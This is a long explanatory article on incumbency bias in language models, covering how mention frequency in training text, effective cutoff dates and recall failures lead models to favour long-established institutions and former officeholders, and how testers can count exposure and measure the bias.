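# Do Language Models Favor Established Institutions? Measuring and Correcting Incumbency Bias from Training-Text Frequency

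## What it would mean for a model to favor incumbents

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next word. Its answers about companies, governments, universities and other institutions therefore depend on how that text describes them, and long-established institutions appear in it far more often than recent ones. Incumbency bias is a model's tendency to favor the institution, leader or product mentioned more often in the text, beyond what the evidence supports. The incumbent is the long-established candidate, and the newcomer is the recently risen one. Where an office has changed hands, the incumbent is the former officeholder and the newcomer is the successor.

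In a simple case of the problem, ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini all still named Francis as Pope at the end of May 2025, though he had died on April 21 and Leo XIV had succeeded him. Journalists were testing them for a study by 22 public broadcasters, published by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) as *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In the same study, ChatGPT named Olaf Scholz as Chancellor of Germany and Jens Stoltenberg as secretary general of NATO. Friedrich Merz had become Chancellor a month earlier, and Mark Rutte already held the NATO post, according to DW's *AI chatbots fail at accurate news, major study reveals* (2025). The EBU lists outdated information among the most common problems but gives no count of it, so these cases don't show how often the error occurs.

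Copilot's answer is the oddest, because it also gave the date of Francis's death. Its source was the Dutch Wikipedia article on Francis. ChatGPT linked to Wikipedia's article on the Finnish broadcaster Yle, which was irrelevant to the question, and Gemini gave no link. All three gave the same wrong name, but the errors may have different causes and may need different fixes.

### From training text to answer

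Developers first train a model on a body of documents called the training text, or pretraining corpus. As Chang and Bergen (2023) describe in *Language Model Behavior*, the model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of one. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, over many examples to improve these predictions. The model's stored knowledge is whatever it can later answer from the weights alone.

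The training text ends at a cutoff date. Later facts must come from another source, usually retrieval, in which software finds documents and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. The Wikipedia link in Copilot's reply suggests that retrieval returned a page about the former Pope.

How likely a model is to retain a fact from before its cutoff depends heavily on exposure, the number of times an entity and its other names occur in the training text. A few entities occur constantly, while the many that occur rarely make up the long tail. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, explain that if a fact *f* makes up a share p(*f*) of the training text, its expected effect on the weights at each step is proportional to p(*f*). A fact that occurs a thousand times as often therefore has, on average, a thousand times the effect. Updates from more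 common text can also overwrite what the model learned from a rare fact. And when the right name is rare, the model can often score better in training by predicting something common and generic. A recently founded institution starts out in the long tail, even if it already leads its field, because it has had little time to accumulate mentions.

### Three faults behind the same wrong answer

A model may pass over a newcomer because it never learned about the newcomer. It may have learned the newer fact but still answer with the older one. Or it may know both candidates well enough and prefer the familiar name. Here, a model knows a fact if it can give that fact in response to some fair wording of the question.

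Vietnam's redrawn provinces are a clear example of models simply lacking a fact. On July 1, 2025, the country cut its provinces from 63 to 34, and official tables record where each old unit went. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) tested 67 models on the change and found that at least 20 had information about it. Of the 26 models run locally, 25 gave the correct new province in at most 5% of their answers, however the question was worded. Such models need the fact itself, from a retrieved document or further training, rather than a reworded question.

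A later training cutoff does not always enable a model to recognize a newer name. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026), a study of which names models recognize, tracked the people who wrote two AI companies' technical documents, one released in December 2024 and the other in August 2025. A name had to appear in the training text to be recognized, but appearing there was far from sufficient. Names with too few mentions stayed unrecognized even in models whose cutoff came after the documents were released. The study covered people, but a young institute with a handful of mentions presumably faces the same obstacle.

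The models that did know about Vietnam's reform had a different problem. Hòa Hiệp commune used to be in Bà Rịa–Vũng Tàu province, which the reform merged into Ho Chi Minh City. When Phan and Nguyen asked plainly which province old addresses like this belong to, 14 of the 20 models named only the new province at most 11% of the time. Starting the question with "As of" and a month after the reform raised that figure to as much as 100%. Such a phrase is a date cue, and a newer fact that a model gives only with a date cue is an unused newer fact. The 11% figure excludes answers that named both provinces, and the plain question contains the old province's name, which may itself make the old answer more likely. Even so, adding a few words to the question fixed these cases, so a developer who retrained the model to add the fact would have misdiagnosed the problem.

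Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, define the same condition for officeholders with two inequalities. Write *q* for the plain question and *c* for a date cue. The fault is present when

P(old | *q*) > P(new | *q*), yet P(new | *q*, *c*) is much greater than P(old | *q*, *c*).

Hossain and colleagues also require that the newer name reach a minimum probability under the cue, to exclude models that never learned it. In four openly available models, putting a date in front of the question brought out the newer officeholder in 61–81% of the cases that met the definition. Models may favor the older fact because it appeared more often in their training text. Hossain and colleagues tested that idea only indirectly, by comparing models of different sizes and families, so training-text frequency remains a plausible but unproven cause.

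*Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) includes a question that illustrates preference between two known candidates: which is larger, France or Brazil? Brazil has about 15 times the area, but the training text examined in the paper mentions France about three times as often. A model that relies on familiarity answers France. In the small models trained for the study, accuracy remained higher through the end of training on pairs where the correct country was also the one mentioned more often. A newer document or a date cue would not help, because the areas have not changed. To make the answer depend on area, one could have the model write down both areas before comparing them, or one could alter the training text. When Chan and colleagues evened out how often countries appeared, the early reliance on frequency weakened.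 The accuracy gap alone does not establish a preference, because a model may also have learned the rarer country's area less well. Only asking the model for each area separately can distinguish such ignorance from a preference.

An overall error rate does not separate these cases. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could name the most recent holder of each of 18 recurring titles, including Olympic host city, Nobel laureate and head of government. Two models with no training beyond pretraining gave the holder current at their cutoff for 4% of prompts and a real but older one for 81%. We can't tell from the 81% how many of the newer names the models had stored but failed to use, so we can't choose a remedy for this apparent heavy lean toward incumbents from that figure alone.

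### What an unbiased answer would be

To call an answer biased one needs to know what an unbiased one looks like, and that depends on the kind of question.

A **dated fact**, such as who holds an office, has one right answer for any given date. If the question is in the present tense, that date is the day of asking. A model without retrieval cannot always give the right answer, but it can name the last holder it knows of, give the date of that knowledge, and lower its confidence as time passes. Suppose an office changes hands at random moments, once every five years on average, and the model's cutoff was one year ago. The chance of at least one change since then is 1 − e^(−1/5), or about 18%, so the model should name the holder it knows with about 82% confidence. To do this, it needs to know how much time has passed, which models are poor at judging. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that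 models tuned to follow instructions place the current year within a year of the end of their training data. Unless the prompt contains a date, such a model may answer as though its information were nearly up to date.

For a **comparison on a measurable quantity**, such as revenue, enrollment or land area, the standard is merit: the quantity that the question asks about, measured independently of fame. Chan and colleagues use a regression that makes this precise. In outline, for two candidates with *n*₁ and *n*₂ mentions and true values *v*₁ and *v*₂,

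log-odds of choosing the first = *b* + *w*ₙ log(*n*₁/*n*₂) + *w*ᵥ log(*v*₁/*v*₂).

The term *b* captures any habit of choosing whichever name comes first or last in the prompt, which is why every pair appears in both orders. A model that knows the true values and uses them should have *b* and *w*ₙ at zero, so that only *w*ᵥ affects its choice. If *w*ₙ stays positive and two pairs have the same gap in merit, the model leans more toward the incumbent in the pair where the incumbent is more famous.

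A recommendation between equal options has no single right answer, so the standard applies to many answers taken together. Suppose a famous supplier and a new one have the same price, delivery times and customer ratings. Over 100 independent requests, with the order of the names alternating, an even-handed model that must pick one would choose each about 50 times, and the count for each would fall between 40 and 60 in about 95% of such trials. Seventy picks for either supplier would show a clear lean. A correction for incumbency bias can overshoot into recency bias, which is a preference for something merely because it has a newer date.

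A fair objection to this test is that a long record of deliveries is a reason to trust a supplier, so choosing the older firm on that basis can be reasonable. The options are equal only if the descriptions also give both firms equal track records. Swapping the two names between the descriptions provides a further check, because any effect that follows the name cannot come from the stated facts.

The hardest kind is the **open judgment with no agreed answer**, such as which university is strongest in a field or which policy institute has the best ideas. Experts disagree about how to weigh size, originality and influence, so there is no measured merit to compare the model's answer with. A panel's ranking doesn't solve this problem, since fame may shape the panelists' impressions too. Fame is also likely to affect the model's answers to these questions. Models often treat well-known entities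 as more important than obscure ones, according to *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026), which examines whether exposure is the reason.

A tester can check such judgments only indirectly, by changing details that should make no difference and seeing whether the verdict changes. The tester can hide the names and leave the descriptions, or attach the famous name to the other institution's record. The tester can also add new evidence in the newcomer's favor, which should make a difference, and see whether it does. If the model praises a research record under a famous name but calls the same record thin under an unknown one, the name is affecting the judgment. This result doesn't establish which institution is strongest.

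### When fame is good evidence

Favoring the better-known institution is often sensible. Large universities publish more papers and employ more people who write about them. Firms that serve customers well tend to grow, and larger firms get more coverage. Chan and colleagues found that countries with more land also get more mentions. A model with no other information about two candidates will therefore often do better than chance by choosing the one mentioned more. Under the definition at the start of this section, that choice is not a bias, because the evidence supports it, though weakly.

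Other evidence should be able to outweigh how often a firm is mentioned. Suppose that in a stable field the more-mentioned of two firms is the better one 80% of the time, so the odds start at 4 to 1 for the incumbent. (This number and all later ones are invented, except those credited to a study.) An independent audit then produces a result that is *k* times as likely if the newcomer is the better firm than if the incumbent is, which changes the odds to 4/*k* to 1. If *k* = 2, the odds are still 2 to 1 for the incumbent, and a model that sticks with it is reasoning well. If *k* = 8, the odds are 2 to 1 for the newcomer, and a model that sticks with the incumbent shows incumbency bias in the exact sense.

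The rule's average accuracy also doesn't show whom its errors harm. Someone who always picks the more famous firm is wrong in one pair out of five, and each time they pass over a newcomer that was the better firm. A newcomer's merit makes no difference to the outcome until its fame catches up.

It is also unclear whether models treat frequency as evidence, as this defense requires. A model that took mentions as a sign of size should pick the less-mentioned country when asked which of two is *smaller*. Chan and colleagues tested an early version of OLMo-2 32B, whose training data and intermediate versions are public, on nine comparisons in which the correct answer was the smaller value. In eight of them, frequency was the best predictor of the model's choice, although the more-mentioned candidate is typically wrong in such comparisons. They interpret this as an effect of raw frequency rather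 than partial understanding of the task. The model had seen only 9 billion of its eventual 5 trillion training tokens, so the result concerns how the habit begins and cannot establish how finished models behave.

The case for relying on fame fails when a field changes quickly. Suppose new technology reshuffles the firms, so that the more-mentioned firm is now better in only 45% of pairs. A model that still favors that firm with 80% confidence is overconfident by 35 points. It would be right more often if it picked at random, and more often still if it always picked the less-mentioned firm. If the figure drops only to 60%, the more-mentioned firm is still the better guess, but the same model is overconfident by 20 points. A test that scores only which firm the model picks would miss this overconfidence.

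Mention counts reflect such a change slowly because they add up all the years in the training text. If an incumbent gets 1,000 mentions a year for 20 years, and a newcomer appears at the start of the 20th year and gets 3,000 mentions that year, the incumbent still leads by 20,000 to 3,000 in total mentions, even though people now write about the newcomer three times as often. If both rates hold, the newcomer catches up nine and a half years after it first appeared.

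## Counting how often, and from when, the training text mentions an institution

Testers can count mentions directly for only a few models, because most developers keep their training text private. The research institute Ai2 publishes its OLMo models along with Dolma, the text it trained them on, so anyone with enough storage can count how often an institution appears there. For models with private training text, testers have to estimate exposure from other evidence.

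### Choosing which names to count

Writers rarely use only one name for an institution, so the count starts from a list of its names. Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia, gives alternative names for many of its entries. Wikipedia's redirects supply more. For example, a reader who types "NYT" lands on the article "The New York Times". Some redirects are not alternative names (a book's title may lead to its author), so Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) picked out 33 categories of redirect by hand in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*. The list should also include former names. If a university renamed itself in 2015, a search for only the new name misses most of what people have written about it and makes an incumbent look like a newcomer.

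Ambiguous names then have to come off the list. Wikidata gives "us" as another name for the United States, and a search for it would mostly find the pronoun. In *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt had GPT-4.1 check each list and kept only the names that it marked as belonging to that entity alone. Such a strict filter probably misses more mentions of incumbents than of newcomers, since writers shorten the names of famous places to everyday words. It would miss every sentence that calls Brown University only "Brown". A loose filter counts too many mentions. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) accepts "Boeing" as a name for Boeing Commercial Airplanes, and a count using that name would credit the division with every mention of its parent company.

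A count for each name is useful alongside the total, because a model may answer a question about an institution correctly under one name and wrongly under another. In an early test, Nishida and colleagues changed only the name in a question, and Pythia-12B gave inconsistent answers for 23.7% of the pairs, with initials causing particular trouble.

### Searching the text

Reading trillions of tokens from start to finish for every name would take far too long. *Infini-gram* (2024) avoids this with an index that treats the whole text as one long sequence of tokens. The index lists every position in the sequence, sorted by the text that starts there, much as a dictionary sorts words by their letters. All the positions where "Stanford University" begins are therefore next to each other in the list, and the software can count them by finding the first and the last. Each step of the search halves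 the remaining list, so searching a trillion tokens takes about 40 steps.

The drawback is that the index takes 7 bytes of storage per token. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (He, He and colleagues, 2025) used a more compact index that fitted an 11-terabyte version of Dolma into 4 terabytes. Looking up 100 entities took 20 minutes, compared with 20 hours using an ordinary text search.

Both indexes find exact strings, so small differences in spelling matter. *Counting Clues* (2025), which uses Infini-gram to count medical diagnoses, searches for each term as written, with a space in front, in lowercase, and with a capital first letter. Infini-gram accepts at most four alternatives in one "or" query, so an institution with several names needs several queries, and their results can overlap. He and colleagues added up the occurrences of every name. When one name contains another, as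 "Boeing Commercial Airplanes" contains "Boeing", adding the counts includes each occurrence of the longer name twice.

An "and" query, which counts places where two terms occur within 1,000 tokens of each other, can help with some ambiguous names. For example, a tester could count "Brown" only where "university" is nearby. An entity linker, a program that works out which Wikipedia entity a phrase refers to, handles ambiguity more generally, but it works poorly for newcomers because an institution with no Wikipedia article gets a count of zero however often the text mentions it. Nishida and colleagues ran an entity linker over the Pile, an open training text of about 300 billion tokens. They dropped every case with a count of zero, since a zero might only mean that the linker had failed, which left 14% of their combinations of a name and a fact. Dropping zeros also discards the true ones,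 which may be the most important result for a newcomer.

Published files can also differ from what the model received, because training cuts documents into pieces and may repeat some sources. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) therefore counts terms in the batches of text that OLMo actually trained on. Counting about 10,000 terms in 2 trillion tokens took 900 processors about a day. Counts of paired terms from whole documents were very close to the batch counts, so the simpler method of counting in whole documents is usually good enough.

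### Estimating exposure when the text is private

The usual substitute for a count is popularity, measured by Wikipedia page views, which are public and don't depend on any one model. But page views measure what people read, not what they wrote, which is what determines exposure. A young institution can also score too low for two other reasons.

A new policy institute may well have no Wikipedia article yet. Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, gave a popularity of zero to any name without one. This rule did little harm in their study because more than 99% of the names in their quiz questions had an article. They counted page views from January 2015 to December 2024, so an institution founded in January 2024 that drew as many readers each month as an older rival would have only a tenth of the rival's total. Counting only the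 latest year would make that comparison fairer, but it would measure current attention, while the model also learned from text from many earlier years.

Another substitute is the probability that the model itself gives to a name. For a name made of *L* tokens, Abdallah and colleagues compute

familiarity = (1/*L*) × [log P(*t*₁) + log P(*t*₂ | *t*₁) + … + log P(*t*_L | *t*₁ … *t*_{L−1})].

Across 22 models, this familiarity score had an average correlation of 0.70 with page views. The figure was 0.51 for the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 0.85 for the largest one tested. Both measures are substitutes for a count of mentions in the training text, and this comparison doesn't check either against an actual count.

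The score also depends on how ordinary the words are. Suppose two three-token names never occur in the training text, and the first token of each has a probability of 1 in 10,000. In a generic name such as "National Energy Institute", the later tokens are easy to predict, say 1 in 10 each, and the score is −4.6. In a coined name they might be 1 in 1,000 each, and the score is −7.7. The generic name looks much more familiar even though neither name is in the training text. Many closed models don't reveal token probabilities, so this substitute is mostly useful for models with public weights and private training text.

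*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* compares real counts with the probability a model gives to the correct answer to a factual prompt, rather than to a bare name. That probability and the model's accuracy together predicted the counts hardly better than guessing the average. Adding measures of how regularly the model's internal representations link a subject to its answer improved the predictions, and about 70% of the estimates for answer terms fell within a factor of ten of the true count. An error that large could easily reverse the ranking of two institutions whose true counts differ fivefold.

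A tester can also use counts from a different model's training text. In a study of Llama and Qwen models, He and colleagues used counts from Dolma without knowing how far it overlaps with those models' training texts. This may work for old institutions, which appear across training texts, but it fails for institutions founded after the counted text was collected. The collection that Mozafari and colleagues indexed ends in December 2024, so an institute founded in 2025 has a count of zero there, even if it appears thousands of times in the training text of a model released in 2026.

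### Do popularity judgments follow exposure?

Mozafari and colleagues made the largest direct comparison between exposure and models' answers about popularity. They indexed all 7.4 trillion tokens used to train two OLMo models, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. They drew 5,000 entities at random from Wikidata for each of five types: people, locations, organizations, works of art and products. They ranked the entities within each type by exposure and kept the 200 least mentioned and the 200 most mentioned, for a total of 2,000.

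They then asked the models about popularity in two ways. In the direct method, the model gave each entity a score from 0 to 1,000, and they averaged three attempts. In the pairwise method, the model picked the more popular of two entities, and they took the majority choice from three attempts. They turned these choices into a ranking with a Bradley–Terry model, which assigns each entity a strength that best explains its wins and losses. The pairwise method took about 4.8 million prompts, so they kept only 400 entities per type.

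The table gives rank correlations with exposure, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. The figures are averages over the five types, except in the last row.

| Compared with exposure | All entities | 200 least mentioned | 200 most mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia page views | 0.755 | 0.101 | 0.408 |
| OLMo 7B, direct scores | 0.614 | 0.235 | 0.302 |
| OLMo 7B, pairwise | 0.737 | 0.283 | 0.450 |
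| OLMo 32B, direct scores | 0.753 | 0.243 | 0.358 |
| OLMo 32B, pairwise | 0.795 | 0.308 | 0.509 |
| OLMo 32B, pairwise, organizations only | 0.784 | 0.378 | 0.427 |

Mozafari and colleagues conclude that exposure largely explains the models' popularity judgments. The 0.795 correlation is weaker support for this than it looks, because much of it comes from joining two extremes and leaving out the middle 92% of each sample. Suppose a model separated the famous half from the obscure half perfectly but ordered the entities within each half at random. On a scale of ranks from 0 to 1, the two halves would have average ranks of 1/4 and 3/4. The variance of those averages is 1/16, the variance of all the ranks is 1/12, and the correlation is the ratio of the two, 0.75. Such a model would therefore score almost as high as the 32B model and slightly higher than the 7B model.

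The figures within each half are more useful for institutions, because an incumbent and a serious challenger may both belong to the most-mentioned 4% of a random Wikidata sample. Among the most-mentioned organizations, the 32B model's correlation was a moderate 0.427. The correlation for organizations in general may be somewhat higher, because correlations shrink when a sample covers a narrow range, and a few stray mentions can change the order of the rarest entities.

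Mozafari and colleagues also claim that the models' judgments agree more closely with exposure than with page views. The table can't establish this because its first row compares page views with exposure, and the other rows compare the models with exposure. Testing the claim requires the correlation between the models and page views, which the paper doesn't report. For organizations and the 32B model, the known figures only narrow that correlation to between about 0.15 and nearly 1. The table does show that the 32B model's pairwise ranking matches exposure a little better than page views do, and that the 7B model's doesn't.

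Even a perfect correlation would not have been evidence of incumbency bias, because the prompts asked about popularity, not merit, and exposure is a reasonable guide to popularity. Exposure can also correlate with merit. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* reports a correlation of 0.62, on logarithmic scales, between land area and mentions across 215 countries and territories, so a model that ranked countries correctly by size would produce a ranking that partly matched one by exposure.

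### Splitting the count by date

A total count doesn't show when people wrote the documents. Suppose a leader held office for 96 months and appeared in 1,000 documents a month, and the successor has held it for 6 months and appears in 2,000 a month. The predecessor has 96,000 documents and the successor 12,000, so the predecessor's total is eight times as large even though the successor appears twice as often per month. Later documents that mention the predecessor would widen the gap in totals.

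Monthly counts show both facts. If nobody mentioned the predecessor after the handover, the last 12 months contain 12,000 documents on the successor and 6,000 on the predecessor. The counts are equal over the last 18 months, and the predecessor has more documents over any longer period. Ordinary training uses the whole span, so the 8-to-1 ratio matters unless the developer gives newer documents more weight.

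Finding the dates is harder than finding the names. Infini-gram can return the documents that contain a name, but web pages often carry no reliable date, and the date of a crawl shows only that a page is no newer than that. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) dated pages in C4, a filtered copy of the web as crawled in April 2019, by when the Internet Archive first saved each address. They put 92% of the pages they sampled between 2011 and 2019, with a long tail of older ones. The Archive had saved only about 65% of the addresses in C4, and it sometimes first saves a page many months after its creation. An address can also be much older than the text on it. A university may have used the same home page address since the 1990s and rewritten the page last month, so this method would date some of an incumbent's newest text decades too early.

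### Why a model's knowledge can be older than its cutoff

New crawls keep picking up old text, so a model's stated cutoff is a poor guide to the age of what it learned. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "effective cutoff" for the date of the version of a source that a model matches best. For 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles, they collected one version per month from April 2016 to April 2023 and measured each model's perplexity on every version. Perplexity is low when a model predicts a text well, so the month with the lowest average perplexity is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

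For models trained on the Pile, the method gave March 2020, the date of the Wikipedia copy in that collection. For the RedPajama models it gave mid-2019, although their developers had included a Wikipedia copy from 2023. Cheng and colleagues searched the RedPajama training text and found that over 80% of its Wikipedia documents predated 2023. Most came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use. Other websites copy Wikipedia articles and leave them up, so a crawl from 2023 contains versions going back to 2016.

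Developers' software for removing duplicates missed many of these copies, including some that differed only in their spacing or citation numbers. One collection, RefinedWeb, excluded all of wikipedia.org but still contained near-copies of its articles from other sites. Removing duplicates can even make the problem worse. The Pile deliberately includes its 2020 Wikipedia copy three times, and models trained on a version without the repeats had an earlier effective cutoff.

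Duplicate copies matter for any office that changes hands, because each old copy of an organization's article names whoever led it then. If each of the 96,000 documents about the predecessor appears an average of 1.5 times, and the newer documents about the successor haven't been copied yet, the predecessor's lead grows from 8:1 to 12:1.

The amount of repetition varies with the crawl. *The Growing Gains and Pains of Iterative Web Corpora Crawling* (2026) compares two crawls of South Slavic websites made two years apart and finds only about 20% of the earlier texts in the later crawl. On average, 82% of the later texts were new to the collection. These new texts may have been years old when the crawler found them, so the figure doesn't measure how much recent writing the crawl added.

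More recently, researchers have tested models with questions about dated events, which requires no access to weights or training text. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) gave a range of models 1,713 questions about news events and looked for dates after which the answers suddenly got worse. GPT-OSS-120B's answers got worse for events from September 2023 on, although OpenAI gives its cutoff as July 2024. Claude Sonnet 4's average score, out of 2, fell from 1.25 to 0.93 for events from February 2023 on, and to 0.05 from December 2024 on, close to its stated cutoff of January 2025. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the developer added less text from the later period. However, refusals also rose from 29% to 47% at the first drop, so the model may have refused some questions it could have answered.

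The newest measurements show a smaller gap. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tests models with 9,000 multiple-choice questions on financial facts that became public between January 2023 and September 2026. It estimates a boundary for each model, the month when accuracy reaches its final low level. Five of the models have a stated cutoff. The boundary matched the cutoff for Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, but fell about two months after it for GPT-6 Astra and four months after it for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's boundary could also vary by subject. Haiku 5.5's was March 2026 for market movements and August 2026 for economic and policy news.

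Cheng and colleagues looked for the date a model matches best, while Li and colleagues looked for the point where its knowledge runs out, so their results don't conflict. A model can know a few facts from June 2026 and still have learned most of what it knows about an institution from much older text. Its knowledge also gradually declines before it runs out. Haiku 5.5's accuracy began to fall in October 2025, eight months before its overall knowledge boundary.

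Anthropic says that Haiku 4.5's training data runs to July 2025 but that the model's knowledge is reliable only to February 2025. Li and colleagues also put the boundary in February, though repeated sampling of their questions gave dates from July 2024 to April 2025. A new institution that became prominent in spring 2025 could therefore be in the training text but almost absent from the model's answers. Coverage was thin even before the boundary. On facts from January 2025, Haiku 4.5 answered 37% of the questions correctly, where guessing would give 25%. If it guessed at random on the answers it hadn't learned, it had learned about 16% of them. Many of the questions ask for exact market figures, which are harder to retain than the name of a new institution.

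## Testing whether the model knows the newcomer

Mention counts suggest which institutions a model is likely to have information about, but the tester still has to check by turning search off and asking the model for verifiable facts about the incumbent and the newcomer. This test comes first because a model with no information about the newcomer can't compare the two fairly, so a test of preference would measure ignorance.

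### Choosing questions and scoring answers

The tester should ask the same questions about both institutions, such as their founding year, founder and home city. The answers should be facts that don't change, since a model that names a former director may only have outdated information. They should also be hard to guess, so the home city would be a poor question for the University of Oslo, whose name contains the answer.

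*The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* controls for guessing by giving credit only for a specific, correct fact that the prompt didn't give away. As a check, the paper also tested 36 models on invented people and products, and the scores were at most 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score for invented academic papers was 0.06, because a descriptive title lets a model guess the contents. A model can probably guess facts about institutions with descriptive names in the same way, so the tester should include a few invented institutions with similarly descriptive names.

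Looser standards can produce meaningless results. *The Discovery Gap* (Sharma, 2026) asked GPT-4o-mini about 112 startups by name and reported that it recognized them 99.4% of the time. The study counted any answer containing the startup's name as a success. Since the question already included the name, even a reply that the model had never heard of the company would have counted if it repeated the name.

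Asking the model how well it knows an institution doesn't work either. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* asked models which of two names they recognized better. Each model's ranking followed how widely the whole panel knew the names, with a correlation of about 0.6, and had almost no relation to what that particular model had shown it knew.

The tester should score correct, wrong and declined answers separately. If two models have the same accuracy, the one that declines less often gives more wrong answers, which can leave users with more false beliefs about the newcomer. *KGHaluBench (2026)* found that Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B both described 38.8% of entities correctly, but Llama declined more often and gave false descriptions of 30%, compared with Gemma's 58.7%.

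A model can decline to answer a question even when it can produce the information with more reasoning. In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) prompted models to state everything they could about 500 entities. Claude Opus 4.6 returned nothing for 90 of them at low reasoning effort and for 15 at high effort. Its coverage of the facts in a reference collection rose from 17% to 31%, so its low-effort answers had left out facts it could produce. A tester can therefore repeat the declined questions with more reasoning, or offer a choice of answers and see whether the model does better than chance.

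### How accuracy depends on exposure

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2023) is the classic study of how a model's accuracy varies with its exposure to a fact in training. For each quiz question, the researchers counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about where Dante was born. BLOOM-176B, whose training text is public, answered 25% of questions correctly when about 10 documents mentioned both, and more than 55% when about 10,000 did.

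They counted how often the two names appeared together, which matters because the count for either name alone no longer predicted accuracy when the pair appeared in fewer than five documents. An institute could therefore have thousands of mentions, and the model could still have been trained on almost nothing about who founded it.

Kandpal and colleagues checked whether questions about rare facts are harder in general. They looked at how well people answered a second set of questions with the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them. People did best on the facts with the fewest documents, while the models did worst on those facts.

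They then tested causation by training a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice. Before the second run, they chose 100 questions from each range of document counts and deleted every document relevant to them, about 30% of the training text. Accuracy fell substantially on questions that had originally had many documents, but changed little on those with few, which the first model had mostly failed anyway. The second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse in general and may account for part of the drop. Even so, the experiment gives much stronger evidence that the documents themselves produce the accuracy than a correlation does.

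Mallen and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, measured a subject's popularity by Wikipedia page views instead of document counts. They tested ten models on PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions generated from Wikidata about subjects ranging from famous to obscure. Accuracy generally rose with the subject's popularity. One exception was questions about which country something is in, because models could often guess the answer from the name.

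Larger models improved mostly on questions about popular subjects. On the 4,000 least popular questions, GPT-Neo 6B scored 15%, GPT-Neo 20B scored 16%, and the much larger GPT-3 davinci-003 scored only 19%. The correlation between popularity and accuracy was about 0.1 in one of the smallest models and 0.4 in davinci-003. In 2022, making a model bigger therefore tended to widen the gap between its accuracy on incumbents and its accuracy on newcomers.

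### What has changed in newer models

The effect of popularity now varies by model. Giordano and Razniewski grouped entities by how many statements Wikidata has about each and sampled 200 from each group. In the table, coverage is the share of reference facts that the model's answer included, and precision is the share of the model's statements that the reference texts supported.

| Model and measure | Under 20 statements | 20–49 statements | 50 or more |
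|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, coverage | 24.2% | 28.5% | 38.7% |
| GPT-5.4, precision | 75.7% | 74.5% | 79.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, coverage | 26.4% | 27.7% | 36.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, precision | 51.2% | 51.0% | 63.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout, coverage | 7.5% | 5.9% | 8.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout, precision | 51.1% | 53.3% | 54.2% |

GPT-5.4 gives more of the known facts about popular entities and is about equally reliable on all three groups. DeepSeek V3.2 also gives more of the known facts about popular entities, and it makes fewer unsupported statements about them. Llama 4 Scout shows hardly any effect, but it gives so few facts about any entity that this isn't a sign of fairness.

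The prompt may have caused some of the difference in coverage. It included a hint that very popular subjects might have 50 to 100 facts or more, and less popular ones as few as 5 or 10. A model that followed this hint would write less about obscure entities even if it could recall as many facts about them. The hint doesn't explain DeepSeek's gain in precision well, because in a separate experiment its precision fell when it was prompted for more facts. Even the least popular entities had substantial Wikipedia articles, so the table doesn't cover a young institute without one.

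A second change is to test storage and recall separately, since a model that answers wrongly may have stored the fact but failed to recall it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested storage by giving the model a Wikipedia passage that stopped just before the fact and having it continue the passage or answer a question about it. To test recall, the paper used four questions without the passage, two in the usual direction and two reversed so that the original subject became the answer. A model passed only if it answered each of the four questions correctly in a majority of its attempts.

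GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the 2,150 facts tested, but without extended reasoning they failed the recall test on 25–33%. In the best models, the share of facts stored was only a few percentage points lower for obscure subjects than for popular ones, while the gap in recall often exceeded 25 points. When models reasoned before answering, they recalled 40–65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly.

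Calderon and colleagues conclude that many failures on rare facts in earlier work came from poor recall rather than missing knowledge. That may be less true of the older models that Kandpal and Mallen tested, since larger models store more facts. It also may not hold for newcomers, because every fact in Calderon's study came from Wikipedia, which developers are likely to include in training. One failed question therefore isn't enough to show that a model lacks the knowledge. A tester can also try other wordings, let the model reason, and give it some context that doesn't contain the answer.

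### Company revenues

The main evidence on institutions comes from Shah, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Reported Cutoff*. They asked models 197,011 questions about the annual revenue of 17,621 companies on US stock exchanges between 1980 and 2022. They counted a figure within 10% of the true one as correct and any other figure as a hallucination, and put replies without a figure in a third category.

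For each model, they fitted a regression that in outline has the form

log-odds of a correct answer = *a* + *b* log₁₀(market value) + a term for the year.

The value of *b* ranged from 0.92 to 1.29. The odds grow by a factor of *eᵇ* when a company's market value is ten times as large. The table shows these factors and those from a second regression for wrong figures.

| Model | Odds of a correct figure | Odds of a wrong figure |
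|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | × 2.5 | × 1.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | × 3.6 | × 1.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | × 2.9 | × 1.8 |
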